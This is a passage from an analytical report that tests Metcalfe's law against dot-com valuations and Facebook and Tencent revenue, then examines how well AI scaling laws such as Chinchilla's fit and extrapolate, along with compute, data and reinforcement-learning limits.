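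Mauboussin acknowledged that the analysis showed only that internet companies had sensible prices relative to one another. This is because the exponent b in his formula describes only how quickly value declines down the list, while the coefficient a reflects the general level of prices. If every share lost 45 percent overnight, a would fall by 45 percent, b would stay the same, and the line would fit just as well as before.

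He nevertheless took the result as a sign that the sector was less overvalued than most analysts thought, because the median dot-com company was worth $53 million while a few giants raised the average to about $500 million. The gap between the median and the average shows how investors had divided $900 billion among the companies, but not whether the companies together were worth that much.

Demers and Lev studied 84 companies that sold goods or services to consumers. They used regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with several others at once, to try to explain each company's price-to-sales ratio (its market value divided by its revenue). Few of the companies had profits that investors could use instead of revenue. Demers and Lev derived three measures from web traffic counts: reach (how many people visited a site), stickiness (how long they stayed) and loyalty (how often they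 returned). Companies with more reach and stickiness had higher ratios in 1999, and again in 2000 after share prices fell. Loyalty was related to the ratio only in a more elaborate version of the model.

Other parts of the relation did not hold after the fall. In 1999 investors paid more for companies that spent heavily on marketing and product development, as if the spending were an asset, but after the spring of 2000 they no longer did, on average. Anyone who used the 1999 curve a year later would have overvalued the heaviest spenders.

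The model passed one real test, because companies whose shares were expensive by its estimates before the fall tended to lose more when it came. But those estimates were relative to the other companies in the sample. The errors in an ordinary regression average out to zero, so it treats the typical company as correctly priced, and it would have done so in 1999 whatever the general level of prices. Both studies also used market price as the quantity to be explained, and neither could show whether an audience would ever produce enough profit to justify that price.

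In *Valuing dot-coms*, Desmet, Francis and colleagues (2000), writing for the consulting firm McKinsey, took a different approach. They valued Amazon by its discounted cash flow, which adds up the cash that a company will generate in future years and counts later years for less. Since Amazon had never made a profit, they imagined the company in 2010 and worked backwards. They wrote down four possible futures and gave each a probability:

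| Scenario | Sales in 2010 | Operating margin | Value in late 1999 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $85 billion | 14% | $79 billion | 5% |
| B | $60 billion | 11% | $37 billion | 35% |
| C | $41 billion | 8% | $15 billion | 35% |
| D | $17 billion | 7% | $3 billion | 25% |

Weighting each value by its probability gives $23 billion, which was Amazon's market value on 31 October 1999. This is weak evidence that the price was right, because the consultants knew the price when they chose the probabilities. The same four scenarios, none of which includes Amazon going bankrupt, give $16 billion with somewhat more pessimistic probabilities and $32 billion with more optimistic ones.

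The method lets a reader see which assumptions to dispute. In scenario B, Amazon's customers increase from 9 million to 120 million, and annual spending per customer rises from $140 to $500. A reader who finds $500 implausible can change it and see how the value changes. Desmet and colleagues also showed that customer or revenue totals can hide large differences between companies. They invented two companies, each with $100 million in revenue and a $3 million loss. One lost 20 percent of its customers each year, while the other lost 46 percent and paid more to attract each new one. Over five years, a typical customer was worth $50 to the first company and minus $1 to the second, so growth would only have added to the second company's losses.

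### Did anyone pay by the square?

Converge Digest's *IEEE Spectrum Refutes Metcalfe's Law* quotes Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly as saying that much of the gap between dot-com prices and the internet's real worth came from optimism based on n², when n log n was a more accurate estimate of a network's value.

Templeton doubted that investors had used the law at all. As he remembered the boom, they often valued companies at so much per visitor, per page view or per dollar of revenue, even when the company ran a community whose members dealt with one another. These rules are all linear, so twice the visitors meant twice the value. He asked whether the market had ever valued a site with 10,000 members at four times one with 5,000. If nobody had invested on that basis, he thought, refuting the law was uninteresting. Desmet and colleagues, writing at the time, support his memory, since they criticised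 analysts for proposing multiples of customers and of revenue three years ahead.

Metcalfe's law could still have influenced a linear rule. A general belief in network effects could have raised the value people assigned to each visitor at every company, without making any valuation quadratic.

The regressions hint at a relationship closer to Metcalfe's law. Investors paid more per dollar of sales for companies with a larger reach. If sales rise in step with audience, market value must then rise faster than audience. A more ordinary explanation is that some sites had attracted visitors before they had found anything to sell them, and investors expected sales to catch up. Demers and Lev didn't test one explanation against the other. They mentioned Metcalfe's law in a footnote to a remark that internet companies needed a critical mass of customers to become profitable.

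During the boom, Gilder used the law to explain the wealth of networking companies, Mauboussin used the looser idea of network effects to explain the gap between Yahoo and its rivals, and Demers and Lev used the law to explain spending ahead of profit. None of them used the law to calculate a company's value. The claims that it influenced investment, made by Metcalfe, Thacker and the IEEE Spectrum article, all date from after the crash.

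There is better evidence that the traffic claim influenced investors, because Crowe presented it to financial analysts as proof of a coming shortage while companies were still building networks. But an accurate traffic estimate had been in print for two years by then, and investors had paid it little attention. In *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (2010), Odlyzko named gullibility as the principal cause of bubbles, which places the responsibility mainly on the people who believed the numbers. On that view, a different slogan might have had the same effect, which makes it even harder to blame Metcalfe's law for the boom. Direct evidence that the law contributed would be a 1999 valuation that priced one community at four times another with half the members.

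## What happened when the network laws were fitted to data?

In 2006 Metcalfe challenged his critics to test n log n on real networks. Two tests of the square law appeared in 2013, one by researchers in the Netherlands and one by Metcalfe himself, and both supported it. Later tests covered more years and favoured steeper formulas. The square law matched Facebook's revenue best up to 2013, but it would have predicted less than half of the company's 2020 revenue.

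### Internet use in Europe

*Empirical validation of Metcalfe's law* (Madureira, den Hartog and colleagues, 2013) tested the law on what Europeans did with their internet connections. *Value of digital information networks* (Madureira, 2011) gives the method in detail. The data came from surveys by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, between 2002 and 2009. Each data point covers one industry or region in one country and year. Network size is the share of firms or households with internet access. As a proxy for value, Madureira used the share of firms or individuals who go online for a particular purpose, such as ordering goods, finding information or training.

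The square law here is y = k × x², where x is the share with access and y is the share who use it for a given purpose. For firms ordering goods online, k was 0.35, so 35 percent of firms would order online if all were connected, but only about 9 percent if half were. A connected firm would be twice as likely to order online when all firms were connected as when half were, which is what one would expect if a connection becomes more useful as others join.

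The square law gave a more precise estimate of k than n log n did for seven of the nine purposes. The n log n formula did better for training and for search engines, which nearly every connected firm used.

This was a weak test of n log n. The formula requires an absolute number of users, so Madureira multiplied the share with access by 2.2 billion, the number of internet addresses in 2010. The logarithm of such a large number rises only from 19.2 at 10 percent access to 21.5 at full access, so the test in effect compared a square with an almost straight line. Access and online services also improved over the same years, so firms in the later surveys may have ordered more online because there was more to buy. Madureira conceded that some survey questions were poor proxies for what they represented.

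In *Testing Metcalfe's law*, Van Hove (2016) found four flaws in earlier tests. Researchers did not always identify which network effect they were testing and in which market. They compared network sizes across markets without scaling them, although five million users may be most of a small country's population but a small share of a large one's. They ignored changes in network quality over time, and they mixed measures of individuals with measures of whole populations. When Van Hove re-examined the European results with these points in mind, the square law fitted better than n log n. This strengthens the case for the square law, but the data still record how many people do something online, not what it is worth to them.

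### Facebook and Tencent

*Facebook Data to the Rescue of Metcalfe's Law* (Nagurney, 2014) reports that Metcalfe used ten years of Facebook data, with annual revenue as the value of the network. He fitted the growth in users with an S-curve he called the "netoid", p/(1 + e^(−v(t − h))), where t is the year, p the eventual number of users, h the year of fastest growth and v the speed of adoption. He then moved a slider in a Python program to adjust the square law until he had "a pretty good visual fit".

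Adjusting A, the value per connection, with a slider can show that the square law passes close to the points for some value of A, but not that another formula would fit worse. Metcalfe also noticed that groups of friends on Facebook seemed to level off near 150, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's proposed limit on the stable relationships one person can maintain. Facebook then had about 1.06 billion users and 150 billion friendships, or one friendship for every 3.7 million possible pairs of users. If people stop adding friends at some point, friendships increase only in proportion to users, so they are unlikely to explain revenue growing as the square of the number of users.

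In 2015 Xing-Zhou Zhang, Zhi-Wei Xu and a colleague made a comparison that Metcalfe had not made with his slider. They fitted four laws to data from Facebook and from Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging services QQ and WeChat, and the square law fitted both by far the best. Zhang and Xu (2023) recount in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law* that Van Hove reworked this test too. When he removed Tencent's unrelated revenue and allowed for changes in quality, the square law's lead grew.

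Zhang and Xu then repeated the fitting with data up to 2020 for Facebook and 2019 for Tencent, and added formulas in which value grows as n³ and n⁴. They used least squares, which chooses the coefficient that minimizes the sum of the squared errors. They reported the typical error as a percentage of the gap between the lowest and highest annual revenue. For Facebook the error was 2.6 percent with the cube, 5.7 percent with the square and 14.3 percent with n log n. For Tencent the fourth power fit best, with an error of 7.7 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for the cube and 10.9 percent for the square.

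*Network Effects in Facebook*, a case study of 2011 to 2017, likewise found that value per user rose faster than the square law implies.

### Predicting 2020 from 2013

Zhang and Xu fitted each law to Facebook's figures from 2004 to 2010, then refitted it with each additional year of data through 2020. The coefficients from each fit show what a forecaster would have predicted at that date. From 2013 to 2020, Facebook grew from 1.23 billion to 2.80 billion monthly users, and its annual revenue rose from $7.87 billion to $85.97 billion.

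The square law fitted to 2004–2013 has a coefficient of 5.03 × 10⁻⁹ dollars. For 2.80 billion users it gives 5.03 × 10⁻⁹ × (2.80 × 10⁹)², or $39.4 billion. The same calculation for the other laws gives these results:

| Law | Typical error, 2004–2013 | Predicted revenue for 2020 | Share of actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 9.6% | $14 billion | 17% |
| n log n | 9.0% | $22 billion | 26% |
| n² | 2.7% | $39 billion | 46% |
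| n³ | 6.5% | $98 billion | 114% |
| n⁴ | 10.3% | $232 billion | 270% |

The square law had by far the smallest error in 2013. Fitted only to data from 2004–2010, it also predicts Facebook revenue of $8.2 billion for 2013, within 5 percent of the true figure. A forecaster in 2013 had good reason to trust it, but its forecast for 2020 would have been less than half of Facebook's actual revenue.

This test is generous because it uses the actual number of users in 2020. In 2015, the netoid fitted to Facebook's growth put the peak at 1.45 billion users. With that many users, the square law fitted to data up to 2014 gives revenue of at most about $12 billion a year. By 2020 Facebook had almost twice as many users as the predicted peak, and the refitted netoid put the peak at 3.03 billion. As Sandberg and colleagues described, early data provide very little information about where an S-curve will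 level off.

The cube law's forecast from 2013 was only 14 percent too high, and much of that error comes from 2020 alone. Even the cube law fitted up to 2019 predicts about $97 billion for 2020, when, according to Facebook's financial report, the pandemic brought in users but reduced the demand for advertising and its price. The forecast's accuracy does not show that the cube is the true law and that people simply chose the wrong exponent in 2013, because it depends on where the data stop. Fitted to 2004–2010, the cube law predicts $200 billion for 2020.

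Tencent's revenue is another reason for doubt, because all five laws, when fitted to data up to 2016, predicted too little for 2019. The square law had looked stable, with a coefficient between 6.9 and 7.5 billionths of a dollar in every fit that ended between 2010 and 2016. But Tencent earned $54 billion from 1.89 billion users in 2019, and for that many users the square law predicts $25 billion, the cube $30 billion and the fourth power $34 billion.

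### Why the coefficient kept moving

If value really grew as the square of users, adding more years would leave the coefficient roughly where it was. At Facebook it doubled between the fit that ended in 2013 and the one that ended in 2020:

| Last year in the fit | 2010 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square law, 10⁻⁹ dollars | 5.44 | 4.80 | 5.03 | 5.70 | 7.08 | 8.85 | 10.13 |
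| Cube law, 10⁻¹⁸ dollars | 9.12 | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.56 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 4.20 |

The cube law's coefficient halved between 2010 and 2013, then hardly changed. Zhang and Xu suggest that large networks gain value from groups as well as pairs, as Reed argued, and that the right law should therefore lie between n² and 2^n. But an exponent of 3 doesn't follow from Reed's argument, and the best-fitting exponent at Tencent had already risen to 4.

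Under the square law, revenue per user should rise in proportion to the number of users. Facebook's users multiplied by about 2.3 between 2013 and 2020, so its revenue per user should have risen from $6.40 to about $14.60, but it reached $30.70. Something other than the number of users made revenue per user about twice what the law predicts, and the fitted coefficient includes that effect.

Advertising brought in 97.9 percent of Facebook's revenue in 2020, so the revenue figures measure what advertisers paid the company, while its users paid almost nothing. Choosing better which adverts to show, or charging more for each one, raises revenue even if nobody joins. The user count is also incomplete, because Zhang and Xu counted people who used Facebook or Messenger, while the company's revenue included adverts on Instagram.

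No law in which value rises with users can account for Tencent's figures from 2018 to 2019, when its users fell from 1.91 billion to 1.89 billion while its revenue rose from $45.5 billion to $54.1 billion. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that this is why the fourth power fitted best in 2019. By then, about 27 percent of Tencent's revenue came from financial and business services. When Zhang and Xu removed revenue unrelated to social networking, the cube law overtook the square law in 2018 instead of 2017, and the fourth power no longer fitted best. The user count is also doubtful, because it adds QQ's users to WeChat's and so counts twice anyone who uses both.

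The effect of a network's size is hardest to separate from the effect of time. The Facebook data have one point per year, and in nearly every year the company had more users, more experience of selling adverts and more products than the year before. A curve of revenue against users therefore also reflects whatever else improved over those years. At LinkedIn and Weibo, the best-fitting law also became steeper over time, changing from n log n to n². Zhang and Xu think these two networks are still too small to show an n³ law, but the pattern is equally consistent with companies of any size learning to earn more from each user.

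Van Hove's remedy was to control for quality, which he measured as a company's cost per user. When Zhang and Xu added this to their formulas, every law fitted more closely. However, for the linear, n log n and square laws, some coefficients became negative, as if either more users or higher quality reduced revenue. That often happens when two explanatory variables rise together and their effects can't be separated. Cost per user is also a peculiar measure of quality, because cost was calculated as revenue minus net profit, so it already contains most of the revenue that the laws are supposed to explain.

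Comparing regions that had the same products in the same year, but different shares of the population on the network, would separate the effect of network size from the effect of time better than a longer series for one company.

### Costs that rise with value

Metcalfe's idea of a critical mass depends on costs growing more slowly than value. In the 2015 test, however, costs at Facebook and Tencent grew as the square of the number of users, as revenue did. In the 2023 test, they grew as the cube.

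With the coefficients for Facebook, revenue is 4.20 × 10⁻¹⁸ × n³ and cost is 2.81 × 10⁻¹⁸ × n³. Because the exponents are the same, cost is 67 percent of revenue at any size. If these formulas were exact, Facebook would have been profitable with a thousand users. If the cost coefficient had been larger than the revenue coefficient, growth would never have made it profitable. Facebook made money because it earned more from each user than it spent, and the exponent doesn't explain why.

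Facebook's cost per user rose from $6.86 in 2014 to $20.30 in 2020, which does not support a start-up plan that assumes a fixed cost of $100 per user. But the cost curve is weaker evidence than it seems, because cost is revenue minus profit and so has to follow revenue closely unless the profit margin changes a lot. Companies also spend more when they have more money, so higher revenue may have led to the higher costs.

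### Other networks and other measures

Netflix subscribers pay for films and series and gain little from one another, and the company's figures fit Sarnoff's linear law best, as the theory would suggest. But enterprise value, roughly the cost of buying a company and paying off its debts, rises linearly with the number of active users at both Netflix and Facebook. The same network can therefore appear to follow the square law when value is measured by revenue and the linear law when it is measured by enterprise value.

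Wang, Wang and Jiang (2023), in *Emergence of Metcalfe's Law*, observe that researchers have confirmed several conflicting network laws with data, and conclude that more data won't settle which is right. They modeled network traffic and worked out which law follows from different assumptions about how many contacts members have and how many of those contacts receive each message. The square law appears under a wide range of assumptions. The cube law never appears if the rate at which each member sends data doesn't depend on the size of the network. That fits the Facebook figures, where revenue per user grew too fast for the square law, but the parallel is loose because traffic is a poor measure of value, as Odlyzko's prices per megabyte showed.

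Wang and colleagues also fitted the laws to a real data set and found that all of them fit. They added extra terms to each formula, so the square law became an² + bn + c and the cube law became an³ + bn² + cn + d. Setting a to zero turns the cube formula into a square one, and the square formula into a straight line. The cube can therefore never fit worse than the square, or the square worse than the straight line. Zhang and Xu avoided this problem by giving every law a single coefficient.

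Some analysts have used the square law to value Bitcoin. Zhang and Xu cite Alabi, who argued in 2017 that cryptocurrency networks appear to follow Metcalfe's law, and Peterson, who argued in 2018 that Bitcoin's price follows it over the medium to long term. The objections to using Facebook's revenue apply more strongly here. Bitcoin has no revenue, so value has to mean the market price. A rising price attracts new buyers, so users and price would rise together even if the number of users had no effect on what a coin was worth. Users are also hard to count, because one person can hold many addresses. And if enough traders believe the law, they may pay the price it predicts, at least for a while, so the data would fit the law without showing that a coin is worth that much.

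### A small coefficient

In *Metcalfe's Law*, the essayist Gwern (2023) thinks networks do gain value much as Metcalfe guessed, and he considers Odlyzko and Tilly's case against the law theoretically flawed and contradicted by the data. But he points out that the coefficients are not very large, so a network may have to become enormous before the effect matters economically, and that there are hints of diseconomies of scale. He concludes that the law may be true but "too dangerous to hold as an overriding strategic principle".

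The first half of this judgement depends on the revenue of companies such as Facebook and Tencent, so it has all the problems of those figures. Revenue did grow much faster than n log n at both companies, which counts against Odlyzko and Tilly if revenue is an acceptable measure of value, but the figures don't show that the number of users caused this growth.

The warning has better support. With the coefficient fitted to Facebook data for 2004–2013, a network of one million users would earn about $5,000 a year, or half a cent per user. Ten million users would bring in about $500,000, and a hundred million about $50 million. If serving each user cost $1 a year, the network would break even at roughly 200 million users. Very few networks become that large, and a founder would have to pay for the losses until then.

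Even these figures may be unreliable for small networks, because least squares gives most weight to the years with the most revenue. The cube law's typical error over 2004–2020 was $2.19 billion, more than Facebook's entire revenue in 2010. The curve could be badly wrong about the company's first years without affecting the fit much, and those are the years that matter to a start-up deciding whether to accept losses. The tests also included only networks that had survived long enough to publish years of accounts, so a founder can't use the fitted curves to estimate how likely a small network is to become a large one.

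## What do AI scaling laws measure, and how far do they hold?

The effects of size and time couldn't be separated in the Facebook and Tencent figures. AI researchers can separate them because they produce their own data. They train dozens or hundreds of models, varying the model size and the amount of training text while keeping the rest of the method the same.

AI scaling laws measure loss. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A loss of 1.92 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 15 percent (e^−1.92). Whether a lower loss makes a model more useful is a separate question.

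### From training runs to a formula

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, as long as the other two aren't holding the model back. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5 percent, and ten times the compute cuts it by about 11 percent. The formula set no lower limit on the loss, though the team expected the curve to flatten eventually. The arrangement of the parameters hardly mattered, since a model with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48.

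Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their method starts from the amount of arithmetic that training requires. For each token, a model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Training therefore takes roughly 6 × n × d operations, where n is the number of parameters and d the number of tokens, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens.

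In one set of experiments, researchers fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against model size, the final losses for each budget form a U-shaped curve, because small models lack capacity and very large ones use up the budget before training on enough text. The lowest point of each curve gives the best model size for that budget, and the losses at these points make up the curve of loss against compute.

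They then fitted one formula to all the runs:

loss = floor + a/n^α + b/d^β

The floor is the loss of a perfect predictor, the second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. A program finds the best values for the floor, a, b, α and β. People often call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model the team built to test it.

### What ten times more compute buys

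The fitted constants are a loss floor of 1.6934, a = 406.4, α = 0.3392, b = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is therefore 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.3392, or 0.085, and its data penalty is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.2849, or 0.142. Adding both to the floor gives a predicted loss of 1.921.

Ten times the compute pays for about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data, because the two multiply.

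| Compute | Chinchilla's | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Loss above the floor | 0.227 | 0.160 | 0.113 |
| Loss | 1.921 | 1.854 | 1.806 |
| Typical probability of the right token | 14.6% | 15.7% | 16.4% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above the floor. The first lowers the total loss by 0.067 and the second by 0.047. Unlimited compute would raise the typical probability given to the correct token to 18.4 percent. The 2020 formula, which has no floor, predicts much larger gains at this scale. It takes 11 percent off the whole loss with each tenfold increase, compared with 3.5 and then 2.6 percent under the formula with a floor.

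All three columns are extrapolations. The largest model in the fit had 16 billion parameters.

### Revised advice and revised constants

For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Researchers normally reduce it towards the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, before the rate had come down. A shorter run with its own schedule would have reached a lower loss. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. The best model size follows a slight curve as compute increases, so a trend fitted to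 small models is a poor guide to large ones.

Chinchilla was trained to test the formula, with about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens of training text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation, including a broad set of exam questions, where it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0. The formula's constants imply that a model with Chinchilla's ratio of training text to parameters would match Gopher's predicted loss with about a third of the compute. Companies that had followed the older curve had been wasting much of their compute, although that curve fitted its own data very well.

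The constants of the newer formula also had problems. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then repeated the fit. They found that the original program had stopped before reaching the best answer. The original team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the resulting numbers were small enough to end the search early. The original team confirmed this. The early stop also explained why the published range for one exponent was suspiciously narrow. It would have taken about 600,000 runs to justify a range that narrow.

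The refit has a higher floor, 1.817, and a data exponent of 0.366 instead of 0.285. Its optimum is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used, whereas the original constants imply about 70. For the sizes in the table above, it predicts losses of 1.974, 1.921 and 1.886. Under the original constants, a company could reach a loss of 1.80 with about 145 times Chinchilla's compute, but under the refit no amount of compute would be enough. The refitted floor has a standard error of 0.03, so we can't tell from the data which forecast is right.

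Other laboratories' fits have given other exponents. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares model designs by training each at seven sizes, from 60 million to a billion parameters, and *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits the formula to 117 runs on program code. If a developer splits compute in the best way, the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute with exponent αβ/(α + β), which makes the fits comparable:

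| Runs | α (size) | β (data) | Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed text, 2022 fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | 88 times |
| The same runs, 2024 refit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 49 times |
| Mixed text, 2026 (standard design) | 0.252 | 0.213 | about 400 times |
| Program code, 2025 | 0.485 | 0.298 | 43 times |

The last column needs care, because a fit with a steeper exponent often has a higher floor, as in the 2024 refit, and so leaves less loss to remove. Small errors in the search for the best fit also matter beyond one paper. On four published sets of runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei found that the usual method's fitting error was between 2 and 180 percent above the smallest achievable.

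### How far the relation has held

Kaplan and colleagues reported power laws over eight orders of magnitude in compute (a factor of 100 million), six in model size and more than two in data. Bengio and colleagues say that the relation has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, up to today's leading systems. These claims are about the general shape of the relation, and no single set of constants has held over the whole range. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their points, the lines led to different predictions.

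How far a particular fit has predicted correctly beyond its own data matters more to an investor. Lourie and colleagues, described earlier, used small models to predict results for models about eight times their size. *Olmo Hybrid* extrapolated much further. Its fit used models of up to a billion parameters and predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.3 percent and of a 32-billion-parameter model to within 1.7 percent. The 32-billion-parameter model used roughly 1,100 times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

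The model's loss was 2.02, somewhat better than the predicted 2.05, an error of 1.7 percent. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the argument concerns small changes in loss. With the constants that *Olmo Hybrid* gives for fixed exponents, lowering the loss by that much would take about twice the compute. The curve did correctly predict the direction and rough size of the gain.

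The standard formula did worse in a second long extrapolation. *Meta Models* (2026) uses Delphi, a suite of 88 runs by Held and the Marin Community that all share one training method. It fits 81 runs of up to 3 × 10^20 operations and predicts the seven larger ones, the largest 333 times beyond the fitted range. A plain Chinchilla fit missed the loss by 0.149 on average. With the 2022 constants, going from 10^22 to 10^23 operations lowers the loss by about 0.126, so the average error was larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. The Delphi team's own earlier forecast missed by 0.018, and a method that corrects the Chinchilla fit using the details of each run missed by 0.009. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), using ten budgets from the same suite, also found that the fitted relationship between compute and prediction error became inaccurate once the fit left out enough of the larger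 models.

One weakness of the Chinchilla formula is that it adds separate penalties for model size and data, so it predicts that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. The 2020 formula put both inside a single power, so the benefit of one depends on the other. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two approaches. On one large set of runs, both the Chinchilla formula and the combined one explained more than 99 percent of the variation in loss, but the combined formula's error on larger models was about a third as large (0.47 against 1.48). On the most distant points of that set, the two formulas had about the same error.

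### What the curve holds fixed

Each fitted curve applies to one kind of data, one model design and one training method, and changing the data can change every constant. For code, the fitted floor is 0.22, compared with 1.69 for mixed text, presumably because code is far more predictable. Another formula, Farseer, fits the code runs slightly better than Chinchilla's, with an average error of 0.82 percent compared with 1.03 percent. But Farseer's floor is zero, so whether the fit implies a limit depends on the formula.

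Better methods usually move the curve without changing its slope. *Olmo Hybrid* compares the transformer, the standard design for language models, with a design that mixes transformer layers with layers that update a running memory. With the exponents fixed at 0.22 for both, the data coefficient b is 83.7 for the mixed design and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the exponent is small, this 12 percent difference means that the mixed design needs only about 1/1.8 as much text to reach the same data penalty. The paper projects that the saving grows from 1.3 times at a billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. At 10^22 operations, though, the projected difference in loss is 0.042, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

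*Olmo Hybrid* explains why the slope does not change with a theory like Zhao and Ren's, in which a model learns separate tasks whose frequencies follow a power law. The exponents depend only on those frequencies, while a better design makes each task easier to learn and so lowers the coefficients. The theory also implies that if the size exponent is α, the data exponent should be α/(α + 1). This gives 0.201 for the transformer runs, close to the measured 0.213, but 0.258 for the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla runs, far from the measured 0.366. The gap was much smaller with the original Chinchilla constants, which theorists had been using.

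Bengio and colleagues cite a central estimate of threefold a year for such savings in compute, and developers have also been raising training compute about fivefold a year. Together these give roughly a 15-fold annual increase in effective compute, and a large share of it comes from the savings, which are not part of the scaling curve.

### Text, power and money

The second tenfold step in the worked example needs 14 trillion tokens. According to Bengio and colleagues, the public internet holds about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and some models already train on amounts approaching that. Pictures and video offer far more tokens, but a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph. Models can also generate their own training data, which works where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In creative writing or strategic planning, errors can build up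 from one generation of models to the next.

A developer can also put more of the budget into model size or train on the same text repeatedly. The formula doesn't cover repetition, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained all the models in their analysis on less than one pass through the data.

Chips and electricity look less restrictive in the near term. If current growth continues, the largest training runs of 2030 will use 4 to 16 gigawatts. OpenAI's planned Stargate site is about 1.2 gigawatts. Bengio and colleagues think the power being built in the United States is probably enough for runs of around 10 gigawatts. They also think chip production could support 100,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, while the trend requires only 10,000 times. They are less sure about money. A leading run already costs about $500 million in computing, the next generation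 may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and compute will stop growing fivefold a year if investors stop funding it.

A scaling law counts arithmetic but not the time and electricity it takes. Lu (2026) argues in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that if each further cut in loss requires many times more arithmetic, a developer can keep scaling only if chips, software and methods keep getting more efficient. Lu compares this with Moore's law, which he sees as having been a shared expectation that organised investment.

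He supposes that a developer spends the same physical resources every year while efficiency doubles g times a year. After t years the total compute, in units of the starting amount, is 1 + (2^(gt) − 1)/(g ln 2). Raising that to the power −κ, where κ is the compute exponent, gives the share of the loss above the floor that remains. Lu sets κ at 0.063. The 2022 Chinchilla constants give 0.155. Over ten years, the formula gives these reductions in the loss above the floor:

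| Efficiency doubles | κ = 0.063 | κ = 0.155 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 14% | 31% |
| Every two years | 25% | 50% |
| Every 16 months | 31% | 60% |

The 16-month rate is an estimate for image-recognition methods between 2012 and 2019. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell much faster, more than 280-fold in two years, but Lu notes that the two figures measure different things.

The table supports a weaker claim than the title of Lu's paper. Efficiency gains make a large difference, but the loss still falls without them. The calculation also assumes a constant budget, whereas developers have multiplied their compute every year, mostly by spending more. Efficiency doublings are required once budgets stop growing, or if a developer wants steady progress at a steady cost.

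### Curves for reinforcement learning

Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning after the initial training. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours on a single graphics processor) for this stage, equal to 3.75 percent of the compute used in its initial training.

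Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a scaling curve. Most of the team did the work at Meta. They measured the share of 1,000 held-out mathematics problems that a model solved, and found that an S-curve in the logarithm of compute gave steadier fits than a power law:

gain = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

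R₀ is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. If B is 1, a run with twice C_mid makes two-thirds of the possible gain, and one with ten times C_mid makes 91 percent. Any further compute can add only the remaining 9 percent.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. On a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted results up to 45,000 hours. These extrapolations reach two to three times the compute used for the fit, compared with hundreds of times for loss. The fits also cover less than two orders of magnitude, because they leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours.

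The ceiling, A, depends on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A flat reinforcement-learning curve may therefore mean that the current method has reached its ceiling, and a different method may reach a higher one.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives two approximate laws from a simplified model in which training changes how often a system picks each of its reasoning strategies. One is an S-curve, and the other is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, with the same gain for every doubling and no ceiling. Both hold only over a limited range, so a developer in the middle of the S could easily mistake it for the straight line. How well the fitted curves predicted later training varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject tested.

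Their experiments also show that such a curve measures a narrow range of abilities. They trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. The pass rate on mathematics doesn't measure those other tasks, whereas loss covers the whole range of text that a model trains on.

### Compute spent on answering

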